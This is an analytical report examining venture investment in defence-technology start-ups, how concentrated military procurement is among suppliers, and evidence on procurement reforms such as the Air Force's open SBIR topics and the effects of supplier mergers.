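The prototype and production markets are less separate than FitzGerald's metaphor suggests. Anduril sells munitions on production contracts and also builds prototypes of uncrewed combat aircraft. The essay also describes the gap better than it explains it, since a firm could be stuck in the prototype market because there is no procurement money or because its product doesn't work. If FitzGerald is right, though, setting up more offices that award prototype contracts would mostly help firms survive longer without bringing them closer to a large order.

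### What these witnesses can establish

Some of the strongest warnings about the market come from people already in it. Garfinkle reports that Mina Faltas, who runs the investment firm Washington Harbour Partners, is reminded of 2021 by the amount of money coming from people with no expertise in the sector. Aidan Madigan-Curtis, a partner at the venture firm Eclipse, complained about "tourist investors" who buy shares because of who bought them in the previous round. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, said the valuations of mid-stage defence start-ups were "completely disconnected from reality".

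All three have something to gain from saying that valuations are too high. Newcomers push up the price that Faltas and Madigan-Curtis must pay for a stake, and Anduril competes with mid-stage firms for capital and might want to buy some of them cheaply. But investors in defence companies also lose if everyone decides those companies are overpriced. Their complaints about valuations therefore run partly against their own interest and deserve more weight than their complaints about ministries, which do them no harm.

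Investors can speak reliably about what they will fund. If enough of them refuse to pay for a factory until a firm has a production contract, the factory won't be built, even if their reasoning is wrong. Investors and founders know much less about why a ministry didn't place an order. A founder knows when the trial took place and when the ministry stopped replying, but usually doesn't know how rival systems performed in tests or whether there was a budget line for the purchase. A founder whose drone performed badly also has an incentive to blame procurement.

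On centralisation, Faltas says it is a misconception to treat the Pentagon as one all-or-nothing customer, because a firm has to win over several separate parts of it. In Europe the complaint is nearly the reverse. FW.MEDIA's *DEFENSE* (2026), from a French technology publisher, says investors have funded Helsing, Quantum Systems, Stark and Cambridge Aerospace on the assumption that they will sell across the continent, while each army keeps ordering according to its own doctrine, procedures and industrial interests. EU states bought €115 billion of military equipment in 2025, but in FW.MEDIA's view Europe lacks a common customer.

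An American investor complains of having to persuade many people inside one buyer, while a French publisher complains that there are too many buyers. Neither describes a single office that blocks everything. The European argument would support more central buying, at least across borders, although European founders also complain about national rules.

### How much money, by whose count

Investors have kept putting money in despite their doubts. Estimates for 2025 range from $9.6 billion to $49.1 billion, mainly because data companies disagree about what counts as a defence company. Ruitenberg compares the PitchBook and CB Insights totals. The Washington Times (2026) reports Crunchbase's total, which covers companies that sell military, national-security and law-enforcement products. For 2026, ClearanceJobs (2026) reports PitchBook's count for the first half of the year, and Garfinkle covers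 the third quarter. Dealroom has two European totals for 2025, one of which it published with the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture fund owned by a group of allied governments.

| Who counted | What the count includes | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | Defence and dual-use firms, even if their main market is civilian | $49.1 billion | about $73.5 billion, January to September |
| CB Insights | Defence and dual-use firms under its own classification | $17.9 billion | no figure |
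| Crunchbase | Military, national-security and law-enforcement suppliers | $9.6 billion | $14.6 billion to mid-June |
| Dealroom, Europe only | Defence start-ups | $2.6 billion | $7.4 billion to 20 September |
| Dealroom with the NATO Innovation Fund, Europe only | Defence, security and "resilience" | $8.7 billion | no figure |

PitchBook's total rose by 80 percent in 2025 and CB Insights' more than doubled. Crunchbase's total for 2026 passed its total for all of 2025 before the middle of the year. Federal obligations to the NatSec100 firms grew much more slowly, by 22 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY '25* (2026).

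PitchBook's investment total for 2025 is five times Crunchbase's, and totals based on wider definitions are less useful for measuring investment in drones. Even the NatSec100 includes the rocket company Blue Origin, a quantum-computer maker and nuclear batteries, according to Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026). The narrower counts are therefore better for comparing investment with weapons contracts. PitchBook also seems to revise its totals as late deals come in. ClearanceJobs put the second quarter of 2026 at about $15 billion, but the growth rate that Garfinkle gives for the third quarter implies a second-quarter total of about $17.4 billion.

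The two European totals for 2025 are especially easy to confuse. The wider one, $8.7 billion, comes from Dealroom and NATO Innovation Fund's *European Defence, Security & Resilience Startups Smash Record with $8.7B Raised* and includes a good deal of quantum computing and space technology. It covers 43 percent of all the venture money that went into European deep technology, according to the NATO Innovation Fund (2026). Dealroom counted $2.6 billion on the narrower definition. Investment nearly tripled from that figure to $7.4 billion in 2026, according to Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026). Comparing the $7.4 billion with the wider 2025 total would wrongly suggest that investment had stalled.

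### Is it going to a few firms?

PitchBook's figures suggest that the money is concentrating. Investors put $19.8 billion into 262 deals in the first quarter of 2026, an average of about $76 million, and $37.9 billion into 269 deals in the third quarter, an average of about $141 million. Almost all of the growth came from larger rounds, since the number of deals hardly changed.

Anduril is the obvious example. In March, S&P Global relayed reports that Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz were leading a $4 billion investment at a $60 billion valuation. FitzGerald cites a May round of $5 billion at a $61 billion valuation. That deal is about a third of the total Crunchbase had counted by mid-June. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) also points to large rounds at Shield AI, which makes autonomy software and drones, and Saronic, which makes uncrewed boats.

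The pattern is similar in Europe. In July the military AI and drone company Helsing raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, eleven days after the drone maker Quantum Systems raised $1.2 billion at $8 billion. Both are in Munich, and together they account for about 40 percent of the European total.

Nexithon says that over 85 percent of the money came from seven rounds of more than $1 billion each. It applies this figure to Europe in some places and to all NATO and allied countries in others. The figure can't be right for Europe, because only three of the seven firms are European: Helsing, Quantum Systems and the Finnish satellite company ICEYE. Nexithon also says that Helsing's was the largest private defence round a European company has ever raised, so ICEYE's was at most $1.8 billion. The three rounds therefore total between $4 billion and $4.8 billion, or 54 to 65 percent of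 $7.4 billion.

Smaller firms have raised money too. European rounds of between $15 million and $100 million doubled in value to a record, Nexithon reports, and the median round in PitchBook's worldwide data rose from $11 million to $20 million. That median covers only firms that raised money, however, so it would also rise if the weakest firms dropped out. Funding also varied widely by product. European drone companies raised $4.7 billion in 2026, about 60 times the $77.6 million raised by ground-robot companies.

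This broadly fits FitzGerald's account and the fear that orders will reach only a few firms, but it proves neither. Production costs far more than prototyping, so the firms building factories would raise the largest rounds even if ministries spread their orders evenly.

Record investment doesn't show that investors have stopped doubting that big orders will come, either. An investment that pays back ten times its cost if a big order arrives, and nothing if it doesn't, breaks even when the chance of the order is 10 percent. An investor who wants to earn 25 percent a year over five years needs a chance of about 31 percent. Investors can therefore buy shares even if they think the order probably won't come. The bet may be sensible for an investor with twenty companies, but each founder has only one. Some of the buyers may also be the tourists that Madigan-Curtis describes, who have not looked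 closely at the orders.

### The November fall in share prices

The totals above do not cover this autumn's fall in AI shares. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November, according to The Next Web. A week later Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which Garfinkle described as a shock to private markets, including the many investments now being made in defence. Nvidia has since reinstated Huang, but share prices have not recovered.

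There is little sign of damage in defence so far. Tech.eu's *Defencetech UFORCE raises $700M, EIC Scaling Club companies raise €4B* (2026) reported on 13 November, eight days after the fall, that the European defence-technology company UFORCE had raised $700 million. One deal is weak evidence, since investors in a round that size had probably been negotiating for weeks or months.

If the fall reaches defence start-ups, it may affect exits first, because companies tend to postpone stock-market listings when prices are dropping. Defense Tech Signals had suggested that 2026 could bring at least one large listing, most likely Anduril's. Europe may be exposed too, because American investors now supply 47 percent of its defence-technology funding, up from 12 percent in 2020, according to Nexithon. The first quarterly totals to cover November should appear early in 2027.

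## What contract records show about who is paid

Contract records help check what founders and investors say, because they show which firm got each order and usually its value. But the results depend heavily on which orders the compilers counted. The best European data cover orders that three governments have announced, while the American data cover nearly everything the Pentagon buys, including health insurance.

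### The ten largest suppliers in four countries

The *Kiel Military Procurement Tracker*, by Wolff, Burilkov and colleagues, lists European military orders by item, supplier, quantity, price and expected delivery date, drawing mainly on official announcements and press releases. *Reforming European defence procurement to boost military innovation and startups* (2026), a brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, combines these data with American contract records to calculate how much spending goes to each country's ten largest suppliers.

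| Country | Total, 2020 to 2025 (2024 prices) | Ten largest suppliers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €256.3 billion | €169.5 billion | 66 percent |
| Britain | €83.3 billion | €64.1 billion | 77 percent |
| Poland | €72.6 billion | €61.1 billion | 84 percent |
| United States | $2,970 billion | $1,074 billion | 36 percent |

The shares come from adding up the study's tables. They don't quite match the European range of 67 to 90 percent given in its text.

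Three of the ten largest suppliers are state-owned companies that don't make arms. One supplies the armed forces with clothing and has the most German orders, €34.1 billion. The others are BWI, which runs the forces' computer systems, and HIL, which looks after army vehicles. Together the three account for 26 percent of German orders, and no drone maker was competing with them. If they are excluded, the other seven firms hold 54 percent of the remaining orders. The next three suppliers can't have received more than €8.5 billion each, or they would already be in the top ten, so the new top ten would hold between 54 and 68 percent.

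A few very large purchases also strongly affect the supplier rankings. Rolls-Royce is Britain's second-largest supplier because of €10.9 billion in orders in 2025, though the table shows almost nothing for it in the previous five years. Boeing's place in the Polish list is mostly due to €9.3 billion in 2024. Start-ups don't sell what these companies sell, so these orders are little help in judging how a ministry treats new firms.

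The tracker counts orders when a government places them, and payment may take many years. Germany ordered €181 billion from 2020 to 2024, while NATO estimates that it spent €68.6 billion on equipment in those years. In Britain, spending exceeded orders, at €138.5 billion against €83.3 billion from 2020 to 2025. Some of that spending was for older contracts, but the tracker presumably also misses orders that nobody announced. Those are likely to be small, the kind start-ups usually win, so the table probably overstates the share going to the ten largest firms.

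The figures for the latest year are also provisional. Bruegel's tables show €10 billion of Polish orders in 2025, but a later update of the tracker, in Wolff, Binder and Morgan's *Leading in spending, lagging in innovation* (2026), shows about €21 billion.

### Why the American share looks so low

The American total includes every contract, so the money outside the top ten pays for things like construction and food as well as weapons. Even the top ten includes the health insurer Humana and the vaccine maker Pfizer. The European data mostly cover announced military orders.

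The eight companies other than Humana and Pfizer received $999 billion in contracts, or 62 percent of what NATO estimates the United States spent on equipment in the same six years. That share is too high because some of the contracts paid for services, but it is close to the German share. The gap between the United States and Europe is therefore probably much smaller than it appears in the table.

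The American data also have a problem in the later years. The recorded total for General Dynamics, which builds submarines for the US Navy, falls from $22.6 billion in 2023 to $0.7 billion in 2025, and the total for BAE Systems falls to zero, though neither company stopped working for the Pentagon. The most likely explanation is that the database recorded some subsidiaries under other names, which would lower the 36 percent figure. Hart (2026), in *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform*, found that the five biggest prime contractors alone consistently get about one dollar in three, but the same five firms add up to only 24 percent in Bruegel's table for 2025.

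Even if the ten largest contractors receive 45 percent of Pentagon contract money, more than half goes to other companies, most of them neither primes nor start-ups. An article on the website 19FortyFive overstates the incumbents' share when it claims that a small number of large incumbents still receive over 99 percent. It seems to assume that the primes get everything start-ups don't.

The table can't show whether central buying raises concentration. The United States has many contracting offices and the lowest concentration, but its market is many times larger than the others, and the problems with the data affect the comparison. Germany, Britain and Poland each buy most major equipment through one central body, yet their shares range from 66 to 84 percent. Among these three, the data can't separate the effect of central buying from the effect of what each country happened to buy.

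### Two start-ups in five years

Bruegel found only two start-ups among the suppliers in its tracker of British, German and Polish military orders for the five years up to 2024. Britain gave Anduril £17 million in 2023 to explore the use of its command software, and Germany ordered four armoured vehicles from the Dutch firm Defenture for trials in 2021. Anduril's contract comes to about 0.03 percent of the British orders in the tracker. Even if the tracker missed twenty similar contracts, the share would be below 1 percent. Larger orders for the German drone makers Quantum Systems, Helsing and Stark came only in 2025.

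A ministry may buy few drones from start-ups because it buys few drones from anyone. Wolff and colleagues used a language model to help sort all 736 orders in the updated tracker by whether they were for the kind of equipment that the war in Ukraine has made important. Such equipment accounted for only about 12 percent of the money. In Germany, spending on it has stagnated since 2020 while total orders rose sharply, so its share has fallen. In Britain, spending on it has risen but its share hasn't. In Poland, both have risen.

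Start-ups selling only equipment of this type would have won no more than 12 percent of the money even if they had beaten the primes in every competition. Ministries ruled them out of the other 88 percent by deciding to buy tanks, ships and crewed aircraft. The person who writes the requirement therefore matters at least as much as the office that signs the contract. Wolff and colleagues suggest that Germany's slow change may reflect a lack of leadership from the top, since only the defence minister endorsed its strategy, whereas prime ministers backed the British and Polish documents. Three countries are too few to test that explanation.

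### A hundred American firms

The best-known American figures come from the NatSec100, a list of private firms compiled by the Silicon Valley Defense Group (2025). The group ranked firms by recent and total capital raised, recent staff growth and other measures of momentum. Firms had to have a defence use and pass a foreign-ownership check. The group used only public data and acknowledges that this leaves out classified work. JPMorgan sponsored the list, and two investment firms helped design the scoring, so the people behind it have an interest in the sector's growth.

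The Pentagon spent $4.1 billion in 2024 on the 100 companies on the 2025 list. SpaceX received more than half of that, and the other 99 firms shared $1.95 billion. Those 99 firms received $856.3 million in 2023, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Spending On Startups Doubles But Remains Scant Overall, SVDG Report Says*, so spending on them more than doubled in a year. It had grown about twentyfold since 2019, which implies a 2019 total of roughly $100 million.

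This growth is real, but the way the list is compiled exaggerates it. The compilers chose firms that were growing fast in 2025 and then looked back at their earlier contracts, so companies that won orders in 2019 and later shrank had little chance of getting in. The number of eligible firms also rose from around 300 to 1,200 in four years, an official of the group told Axios, so the top hundred are now much more select.

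For fiscal year 2025 the group reported $4.3 billion in federal obligations, up 22 percent, which implies about $3.5 billion the year before on the same basis. The $1.95 billion for 2024 is not comparable, because the new list contains different firms and counts money from the whole federal government, not just the Pentagon. The group also used government contracts to rank companies for the first time, as Pickard points out, which favours firms that already have them. SpaceX is probably not in the $4.3 billion or the $3.5 billion, because Pickard counts it among the firms that left the list by going public.

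### Half a percent or nearly one percent

Hart puts the Pentagon's total obligations in fiscal year 2025 at $490 billion, of which $4.3 billion would be 0.9 percent. But a newsletter quoted by Axios put the NatSec100 firms' share of Pentagon contract obligations at 0.5 percent.

The simplest explanation is that the $4.3 billion includes money from other agencies. NASA, for example, is paying Blue Origin to build a lunar lander. If the newsletter counted only Pentagon contracts, 0.5 percent would be about $2.5 billion, and the other agencies would have paid the remaining $1.8 billion.

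A rough check supports this. The Ronald Reagan Institute's figure for fifteen leading firms is also $4.3 billion, but it covers only Pentagon contracts and includes SpaceX. If SpaceX received about as much as in 2024, the other fourteen firms received a little over $2 billion, which would fit quite well with a total of $2.5 billion for a hundred firms excluding SpaceX.

The newsletter may instead have divided the full $4.3 billion by the Pentagon's total budget of roughly $850 billion, which also gives 0.5 percent. The Silicon Valley Defense Group made that comparison for 2024. But the total budget includes soldiers' pay, which companies can't compete for, so a share of contracts is more informative.

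Either way the share is below 1 percent, but it has been rising. Contract money for the fifteen highest-valued defence start-ups tripled between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, according to the newsletter column *Headlines*.

### Capital raised and contracts won

The companies on the Silicon Valley Defense Group's 2025 list had raised $70.1 billion from private investors and received $28.6 billion in federal awards since they were founded. The group describes the $41.5 billion gap as dangerous and unsustainable.

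The gap is partly a result of the method, because ranking companies by the capital they have raised selects those that have raised a lot. Many of them also sell to civilian customers, and investors paid for that business too. Adding one more big company can change the total a great deal. The 2025 list closed before OpenAI and Anthropic launched their government products, and Pickard's account implies that OpenAI joined in 2026. OpenAI has raised more private money than almost any company in history, whereas the Pentagon office that gave it a contract obligated only $170 million in all of fiscal year 2025. Including OpenAI therefore makes the gap look far wider for reasons unrelated to drone makers.

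Comparing one year's awards with all the capital a firm has ever raised is also misleading. It is fairer to compare each firm's lifetime awards with the total capital it has raised, as Defense Tech Signals did at the end of 2025 for eight start-ups worth about $1 billion or more.

| Firm | Main product | Capital raised | Federal obligations | Obligations per $100 raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Drones, munitions and command software | $6.2 billion | $4.37 billion | $70 |
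| Shield AI | Autonomy software and drones | $1.3 billion | $232 million | $18 |
| Chaos Industries | Radar | $1 billion | $3 million | $0.30 |
| Saronic | Uncrewed boats | $845 million | $239 million | $28 |
| Forterra | Self-driving ground vehicles | $649 million | $171 million | $26 |
| Epirus | Microwave weapons against drones | $537 million | $137 million | $25 |
| Castelion | Hypersonic missiles | $469 million | $40 million | $8 |
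| Vannevar Labs | Intelligence software | $87 million | $128 million | $147 |

Anduril accounts for 82 percent of contract obligations to the eight firms. The other seven together raised $4.9 billion and received $949 million, or about $19 for every $100 raised. These figures support FitzGerald's picture of a divided sector better than the hundred-firm totals do. Vannevar has received the most relative to the capital it raised, but it sells software and services and has never needed to build a weapons factory.

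Young firms look worse on this measure because they raise money before they have anything to sell. Castelion, for example, was founded in 2022. Few of these firms had reached the stage where one would expect a large order, so a low ratio in 2025 may partly reflect their age.

### How SpaceX and Palantir got in

SpaceX and the data-analysis company Palantir are the two venture-backed firms that became major Pentagon suppliers before Anduril did. Both sued the federal government in the US Court of Federal Claims along the way.

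In December 2013 the Air Force committed to buying 36 rocket cores from United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, without a competition. SpaceX sued in April 2014. The court briefly stopped United Launch Alliance from buying Russian engines but never decided whether the order was legal. The two sides settled in January 2015, and the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition. It certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket that May, and in April 2016 awarded the company its first launch under the same programme, for a GPS satellite, at about $83 million.

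SpaceX could wait because it had other customers. NASA had given it a $1.6 billion contract in 2008 to carry cargo to the space station, and commercial satellite operators were buying launches too. This is good evidence that a second public buyer with its own budget helps a new firm, but makers of attack drones have no equivalent of NASA.

Palantir's dispute concerned the Army's main intelligence system. The Army planned to pay a contractor to develop a new version, and Palantir, which already had a finished product, argued that the terms shut it out. GAO, which also hears complaints from bidders, rejected its protest in May 2016. Palantir sued the next month, and in October a court ruled that the Army had broken a 1994 law by not properly examining whether a commercial product could meet its needs. The court barred the Army from awarding the contract until it did. An appeals court upheld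 the decision in 2018. The ruling did not oblige the Army to buy from Palantir, but in March 2019 the Army chose its software over a rival from Raytheon, in a deal worth up to about $800 million.

The Palantir ruling is stronger evidence of obstruction than any spending total, because a judge examined the Army's records and found that officials had broken the law. But the ruling covers one purchase by one office, and the Army could have examined commercial products and still preferred to develop its own.

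SpaceX won a launch two years after filing its lawsuit, and Palantir got its order almost three years after filing. The illustrative start-up with 20 months of cash would have gone bankrupt before either outcome, and it would have been suing its only customer.

The ruling doesn't seem to have changed Pentagon buying much. Hart found that commercial products, meaning ones developed at private expense and sold at a fixed price, made up 16 percent of obligations in 2016 and have levelled off at around 19 percent. Hart works for Palantir, which would gain from more commercial buying, but the figures come from public records that others can check.

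SpaceX now has the advantages of an established supplier. Masoud (2026), in *SpaceX and the Evolving Defense-Industrial Problem*, describes it as central to American launch infrastructure and satellite communications. The newsletter Defense Tech (2026) reports that SpaceX won a $2.29 billion Space Force contract for a communications network in May 2026, while it was still arguing with the Pentagon over what to charge for Starlink service during the war with Iran. That award alone is close to what all hundred firms on the 2026 list combined probably received from the Pentagon in a year.

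Schwartz (2026) notes in *State of Play in Defense Acquisition* that SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril are together worth more than the five largest prime contractors yet receive under 1 percent of Pentagon contract money. But investors value SpaceX and Palantir largely for their civilian business, so their market value is a poor guide to how much the Pentagon should buy from them.

### What the records leave out

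Pickard traced the 216 companies that have appeared on the NatSec100 since 2023. Of the 116 no longer on the list, 24 had been sold or gone public, and the overwhelming majority of the rest were still in business. But a company had to be doing well to get on the list, so these figures mostly leave out start-ups that failed in the valley of death.

Subcontracts are also hard to see. The 2025 list's firms had $798 million in recorded federal subcontracts, under 3 percent of their total awards. Hart says the data show little of what primes buy from other companies, so the true figure may be higher. Bruegel credits each European order to its main company, so a start-up supplying the autonomy software for a Rheinmetall vehicle would not appear. The gaps in the data on classified work could matter most for firms that sell to intelligence agencies.

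It is also unclear what share of spending would be fair for start-ups. Drones are cheap, so they look unimportant when measured by spending. The Marine Corps paid $23.9 million for its 600 Bolt-M munitions, less than a third of the price of one F-35 fighter. A ministry could equip every infantry unit with start-ups' drones and still spend most of its money on ships and aircraft.

Most of the money is also committed before the year begins. Hart estimates that only about $100 billion of the $490 billion in fiscal year 2025 went to new purchases, and the rest to existing programmes. The estimate is rough because she identified new purchases partly by searching contract descriptions for words such as "renewal". Start-ups now get about $2.5 billion and would need another $22 billion to reach 5 percent of all obligations. If Hart's estimate is right, that increase is more than a fifth of the Pentagon's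 new purchases in a year.

Old commitments explain only part of the gap. Even if all the money the start-ups received had come from new purchases, it would have been only 2.5 percent of spending on new purchases. Commercial products of all kinds made up 38.5 percent of new purchases, compared with 19 percent of the total. Companies that sell finished products at a fixed price can therefore win new Pentagon business, but most of it goes to firms other than venture-backed start-ups.

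Some people would not see a small share as a failure. In the Hoover Institution's *Venture Capital and National Security* (2026), Dan Berkenstock and Maggie Gray describe start-ups as a privately financed reserve for the US military, with investors carrying much of the early cost and risk. A government that can test many designs at investors' expense has a good reason to order few of them in peacetime. But a reserve is only useful if it can produce weapons when a war begins, and a firm that has never had a production order has probably not built a factory.

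## Reforms tested by comparing similar firms

In 2018 the US Air Force began letting small firms propose their own ideas while still running its usual competitions, in which officials specify what they want. This made it possible to compare similar firms under the two methods, and Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, measured what each kind of award did for the winners.

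Their study is probably the strongest causal evidence on centrally written requirements, but it covers research awards of $50,000 to $150,000, not purchases on the scale of 10,000 drones.

### Two ways to ask for ideas

Congress set up the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) in 1982 to support small high-technology firms. The Pentagon spent $1.32 billion through it in 2018. A Phase 1 award pays a firm to show that an idea could work, and a Phase 2 award of $300,000 to $2 million pays for a prototype. The armed forces can then use the technology only if the firm gets a separate contract.

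The usual topics, which Howell and colleagues call "conventional", come mostly from the Air Force's research laboratory and are very specific. One was for a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From May 2018, each round of competitions also included one "open topic", in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Winners of an open topic got about $50,000 and three months to report whether their technology was feasible for an Air Force partner that might buy it. Conventional winners got $150,000 and nine months.

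The Air Force judged both kinds the same way. Officials independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force then added up the scores and funded proposals from the highest total down until the topic's money ran out.

### Just above and just below the line

The available money determined the cutoff for awards, so firms just above and just below it should have differed by little more than luck. Comparing many such firms shows the effect of the award itself, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. The method would fail if officials had moved favoured firms above the cutoff, but Howell and colleagues found no unusual cluster of firms just above it. Firms on either side also had similar ages, sizes and contract histories.

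In simplified form, their model is:

chance of a later contract = topic average + A × (won) + B × (won an open topic) + adjustments for score and rank.

Winning a conventional award lowered a firm's chance of getting later Pentagon contracts by 8.6 percentage points. The effect of winning an open award was 20.0 points higher, so it raised a firm's chance by 11.4 points.

The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The researchers followed them until January 2023. The effects below are in percentage points.

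| Outcome after the decision | Average, all applicants | Conventional award | Open award | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract above $50,000, outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 | 20.0 (9.6) |
| Venture investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 | 12.4 (6.0) |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 | 17.6 (6.9) |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 | 8.4 (2.8) |
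| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 | −10.0 (5.3) |

The 20-point difference in contracts has a 95 percent range of about 1 to 39 points, taking two standard errors either way. The open award's own effect, 11.4 points, has a range of roughly 2 to 21. Both effects are fairly certain to be positive, but their size is uncertain. Howell and colleagues also describe the gain in venture investment as 178 percent of the average, whereas their main table implies 128 percent.

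The results also call for caution because the researchers calculated standard errors by treating each topic as a group, which is less reliable with only six open topics. They therefore also compared just the two firms on each side of the line in each topic, using a method suited to small samples. The probability of seeing so large a difference by chance was 5 to 7 percent for contracts and below 1 percent for venture investment, so the result for venture investment is firmer.

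The small sample also can't rule out that conventional awards raised the chance of a contract by as much as 7 percentage points. The researchers' larger sample, which includes all 21,365 proposals with surviving scores since 2003, rules out an increase of more than about half a point. In that sample, the estimated effect was −2.0 points for a conventional award and 7.4 points for an open award. The scores for 2008 to 2014 were accidentally destroyed in 2016.

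Two of the four researchers had ties to the customer. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid government employee for the project. However, the *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2025 after peer review, and the code is public.

### Why the specified topics led mainly to more small awards

A conventional award seems to have helped firms only to win more SBIR awards. This effect is only marginally significant in the main sample. For 2003 to 2016 it is smaller, at 5.7 points, but much more certain. Conventional awards also brought no gain in contracts, venture investment or patents in those years. Open topics had not yet been introduced, so they can't have caused the conventional ones to fail by drawing away good projects.

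A likely reason is that a firm spending nine months on a substitute for silver paint ends up with something very few customers want, so it has little to show an investor and not much reason to patent. But it has learned how to answer an Air Force specification, and the Air Force will issue more of them next year. Critics call firms that live on such awards "SBIR mills". In 2019, firms with no award in the previous three years got about a quarter of the Pentagon's Phase 1 money and about half of the Department of Energy's. The Department of Energy's topics are much broader, and Howell had earlier found that its awards did help firms win patents and venture funding.

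A firm in an open topic brings a product, usually one it is already developing for civilian buyers. It then spends three months looking for someone in the Air Force who wants it. If it finds someone, it can tell investors that a very large customer is interested.

Open topics might also have done better because they attracted firms that were ready to grow. Venture investors had already funded 9.7 percent of their applicants, compared with 2.3 percent of applicants to conventional topics. Howell and colleagues therefore looked at 507 firms that had applied to conventional topics before applying to an open one. For these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a Pentagon contract by 16.4 percentage points, while winning a conventional one had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the type of award mattered as well as the type of firm.

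The researchers also compared conventional topics with each other, using software to measure how varied the proposals for each topic were. Firms that won awards under topics with more varied proposals did better on patents. Their advantage in winning military contracts was weaker, and not statistically significant after controlling for firm age, size and technology. So looser wording alone may not win firms many more contracts. Open topics also differed in having firms seek an Air Force partner and, in later rounds, in offering extra public money to those that raised funds elsewhere. The gain in venture investment appeared even without that matching money.

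The results also varied with firm age. Compared with conventional awards, open awards brought firms up to about four years old more venture investment but no clear gain in contracts. Older firms won more contracts but saw no clear gain in venture investment.

The reform matters to the argument about centralisation because it changed who decided what to propose, while the Air Force still held the budget, scored the proposals and signed the awards. A ministry could therefore loosen its requirements without creating a new buying office. But about half of the winners' later contracts came from other services, which suggests that having several possible customers helped. The study can't measure how much, because every firm in it had access to the same customers.

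### How far the reform spread

In 2022 Congress required every part of the Pentagon with an SBIR programme to hold at least one open competition a year. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), which Congress had requested, concluded that open competitions had widened participation. (STTR is a sister programme for firms that work with research institutions.) The review drew on published research and existing data, so it mainly broadens the evidence rather than providing a new causal test. According to Bruegel, firms with these awards make up about a third of companies doing research for the Pentagon but receive only 11 percent of its research spending.

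The National Academies counted 15 services and agencies in the Pentagon that offer such awards. Small firms could always approach offices outside the Air Force, yet for years the Air Force's conventional awards led mostly to more awards. Adding offices may do little for new firms if each one writes narrow specifications.

AFWERX (2026), the Air Force office behind the open topics, says that more than 1,500 companies entered the defence sector for the first time between fiscal years 2019 and 2024. The figure doesn't show how many of them were still selling to the Pentagon two years later.

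In April 2026 Congress extended the programmes to September 2031 and added provisions on commercialisation and on moving technology into use. Cohen, Feldman and Stern (2026), in *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, welcomed the extension but argued that the programmes should serve different purposes at different agencies. At the Pentagon, patents and venture money are presumably a means to equipment that soldiers use, so the Air Force study's result on later contracts is more relevant than its results on patents and venture money, though it is less certain.

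### Framework contracts with several suppliers

A small firm can also win a place on a framework contract, which may have a single supplier or several that compete for each order. Bruegel used American contract records to examine how small businesses' Pentagon sales changed after they first joined a framework, compared with the sales of small businesses that had other kinds of contract.

Sales rose by 456 percent (95 percent range: 298 to 678 percent) for firms on frameworks with several suppliers, and by 168 percent (116 to 233 percent) for firms on single-supplier frameworks. A firm selling $100,000 a year would go to $556,000 in the first case and $268,000 in the second.

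Bruegel rightly warns that these are trends, not causal effects. Officials choose which firms to admit, and may well choose those that are already growing or that they already plan to order from. Such firms' sales would have risen anyway. The Pentagon also reserves some orders on multi-supplier frameworks for small businesses, and it probably uses these frameworks more for things it buys repeatedly. The ranges around the estimates account for chance but not for these factors.

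"Small business" is also a much wider category than venture-backed firms and includes companies that sell office support. A better test would copy the Air Force study by comparing firms that narrowly won a place on a framework with firms that narrowly missed one.

### What happened when suppliers merged

The number of large American suppliers fell sharply in the 1990s. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, invited industry executives to dinner and urged them to merge because budgets were shrinking. The five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract money rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000.

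Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, compared 97 categories of goods and services from 1985 to 2001, using the fact that each merger affected some categories much more than others. Before Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, the two held about 22 and 5 percent of the market for guided missiles, so the merger removed a real competitor. In the Pentagon's "weapons" category, Martin Marietta had 21 percent and Lockheed almost nothing, so little changed. Carril and Duggan measured concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. On that measure, a merger of two firms with 10 percent each adds 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02.

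They estimated that such a merger would raise the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by about 7 percentage points from an average of 42 percent, and the share spent on cost-plus contracts by about 5 points from an average of 15 percent. These shares did not rise similarly for the products that would have been most affected by a merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the government blocked in 1998. This makes it less likely that the increases occurred because firms were merging in markets where competition was already fading.

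The mergers do not appear to have raised prices, though the evidence is weaker. Spending fell in the categories where concentration rose most. Major weapons programmes run by merged firms were estimated to cost 1 to 2 percent more than others, but the range was wide, from about 9 percent less to 13 percent more. The data also contained no unit prices or measures of quality, so a missile that cost the same but failed more often would have appeared unchanged.

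Carril and Duggan think the government kept prices down because it was the main customer, and in some markets the only one. Their explanation supports the case for a single powerful buyer. But more than 3,000 Pentagon contracting offices awarded the contracts in their data, so if they are right, a state can have a lot of bargaining power without signing all its contracts through one office.

The loss of competition is probably the more important result for new firms, since a start-up can't bid for a contract that officials negotiate directly with a prime. However, the study did not measure how many new firms entered, and its main analysis grouped drones with crewed aircraft.

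### From a $50,000 award to an order for thousands

The Air Force study treats a later contract as a yes-or-no result, so a $60,000 study contract and a $60 million drone order count the same. It found similar results using the logarithm of contract dollars, but five in six firms had no later contract, so that test probably also depends largely on whether a firm won one.

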